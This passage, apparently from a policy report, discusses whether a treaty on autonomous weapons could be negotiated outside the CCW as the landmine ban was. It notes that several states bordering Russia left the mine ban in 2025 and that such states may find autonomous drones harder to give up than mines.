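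The remaining possibility is to negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s. About 100 states could write a strong treaty without waiting for Russia. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them elsewhere, because the CCW includes states with very different security interests. The mine ban had 161 parties by 2015, and the production and use of mines fell dramatically even though China, Russia and the United States never joined. But in 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they were leaving it. ThePrint listed such European withdrawals among the difficult circumstances surrounding the talks on autonomous weapons. If these countries joined an autonomous weapons treaty without Russia, they would again be giving up weapons that Russia could keep, and a frightened army would probably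 find autonomous drones harder to give up than mines.
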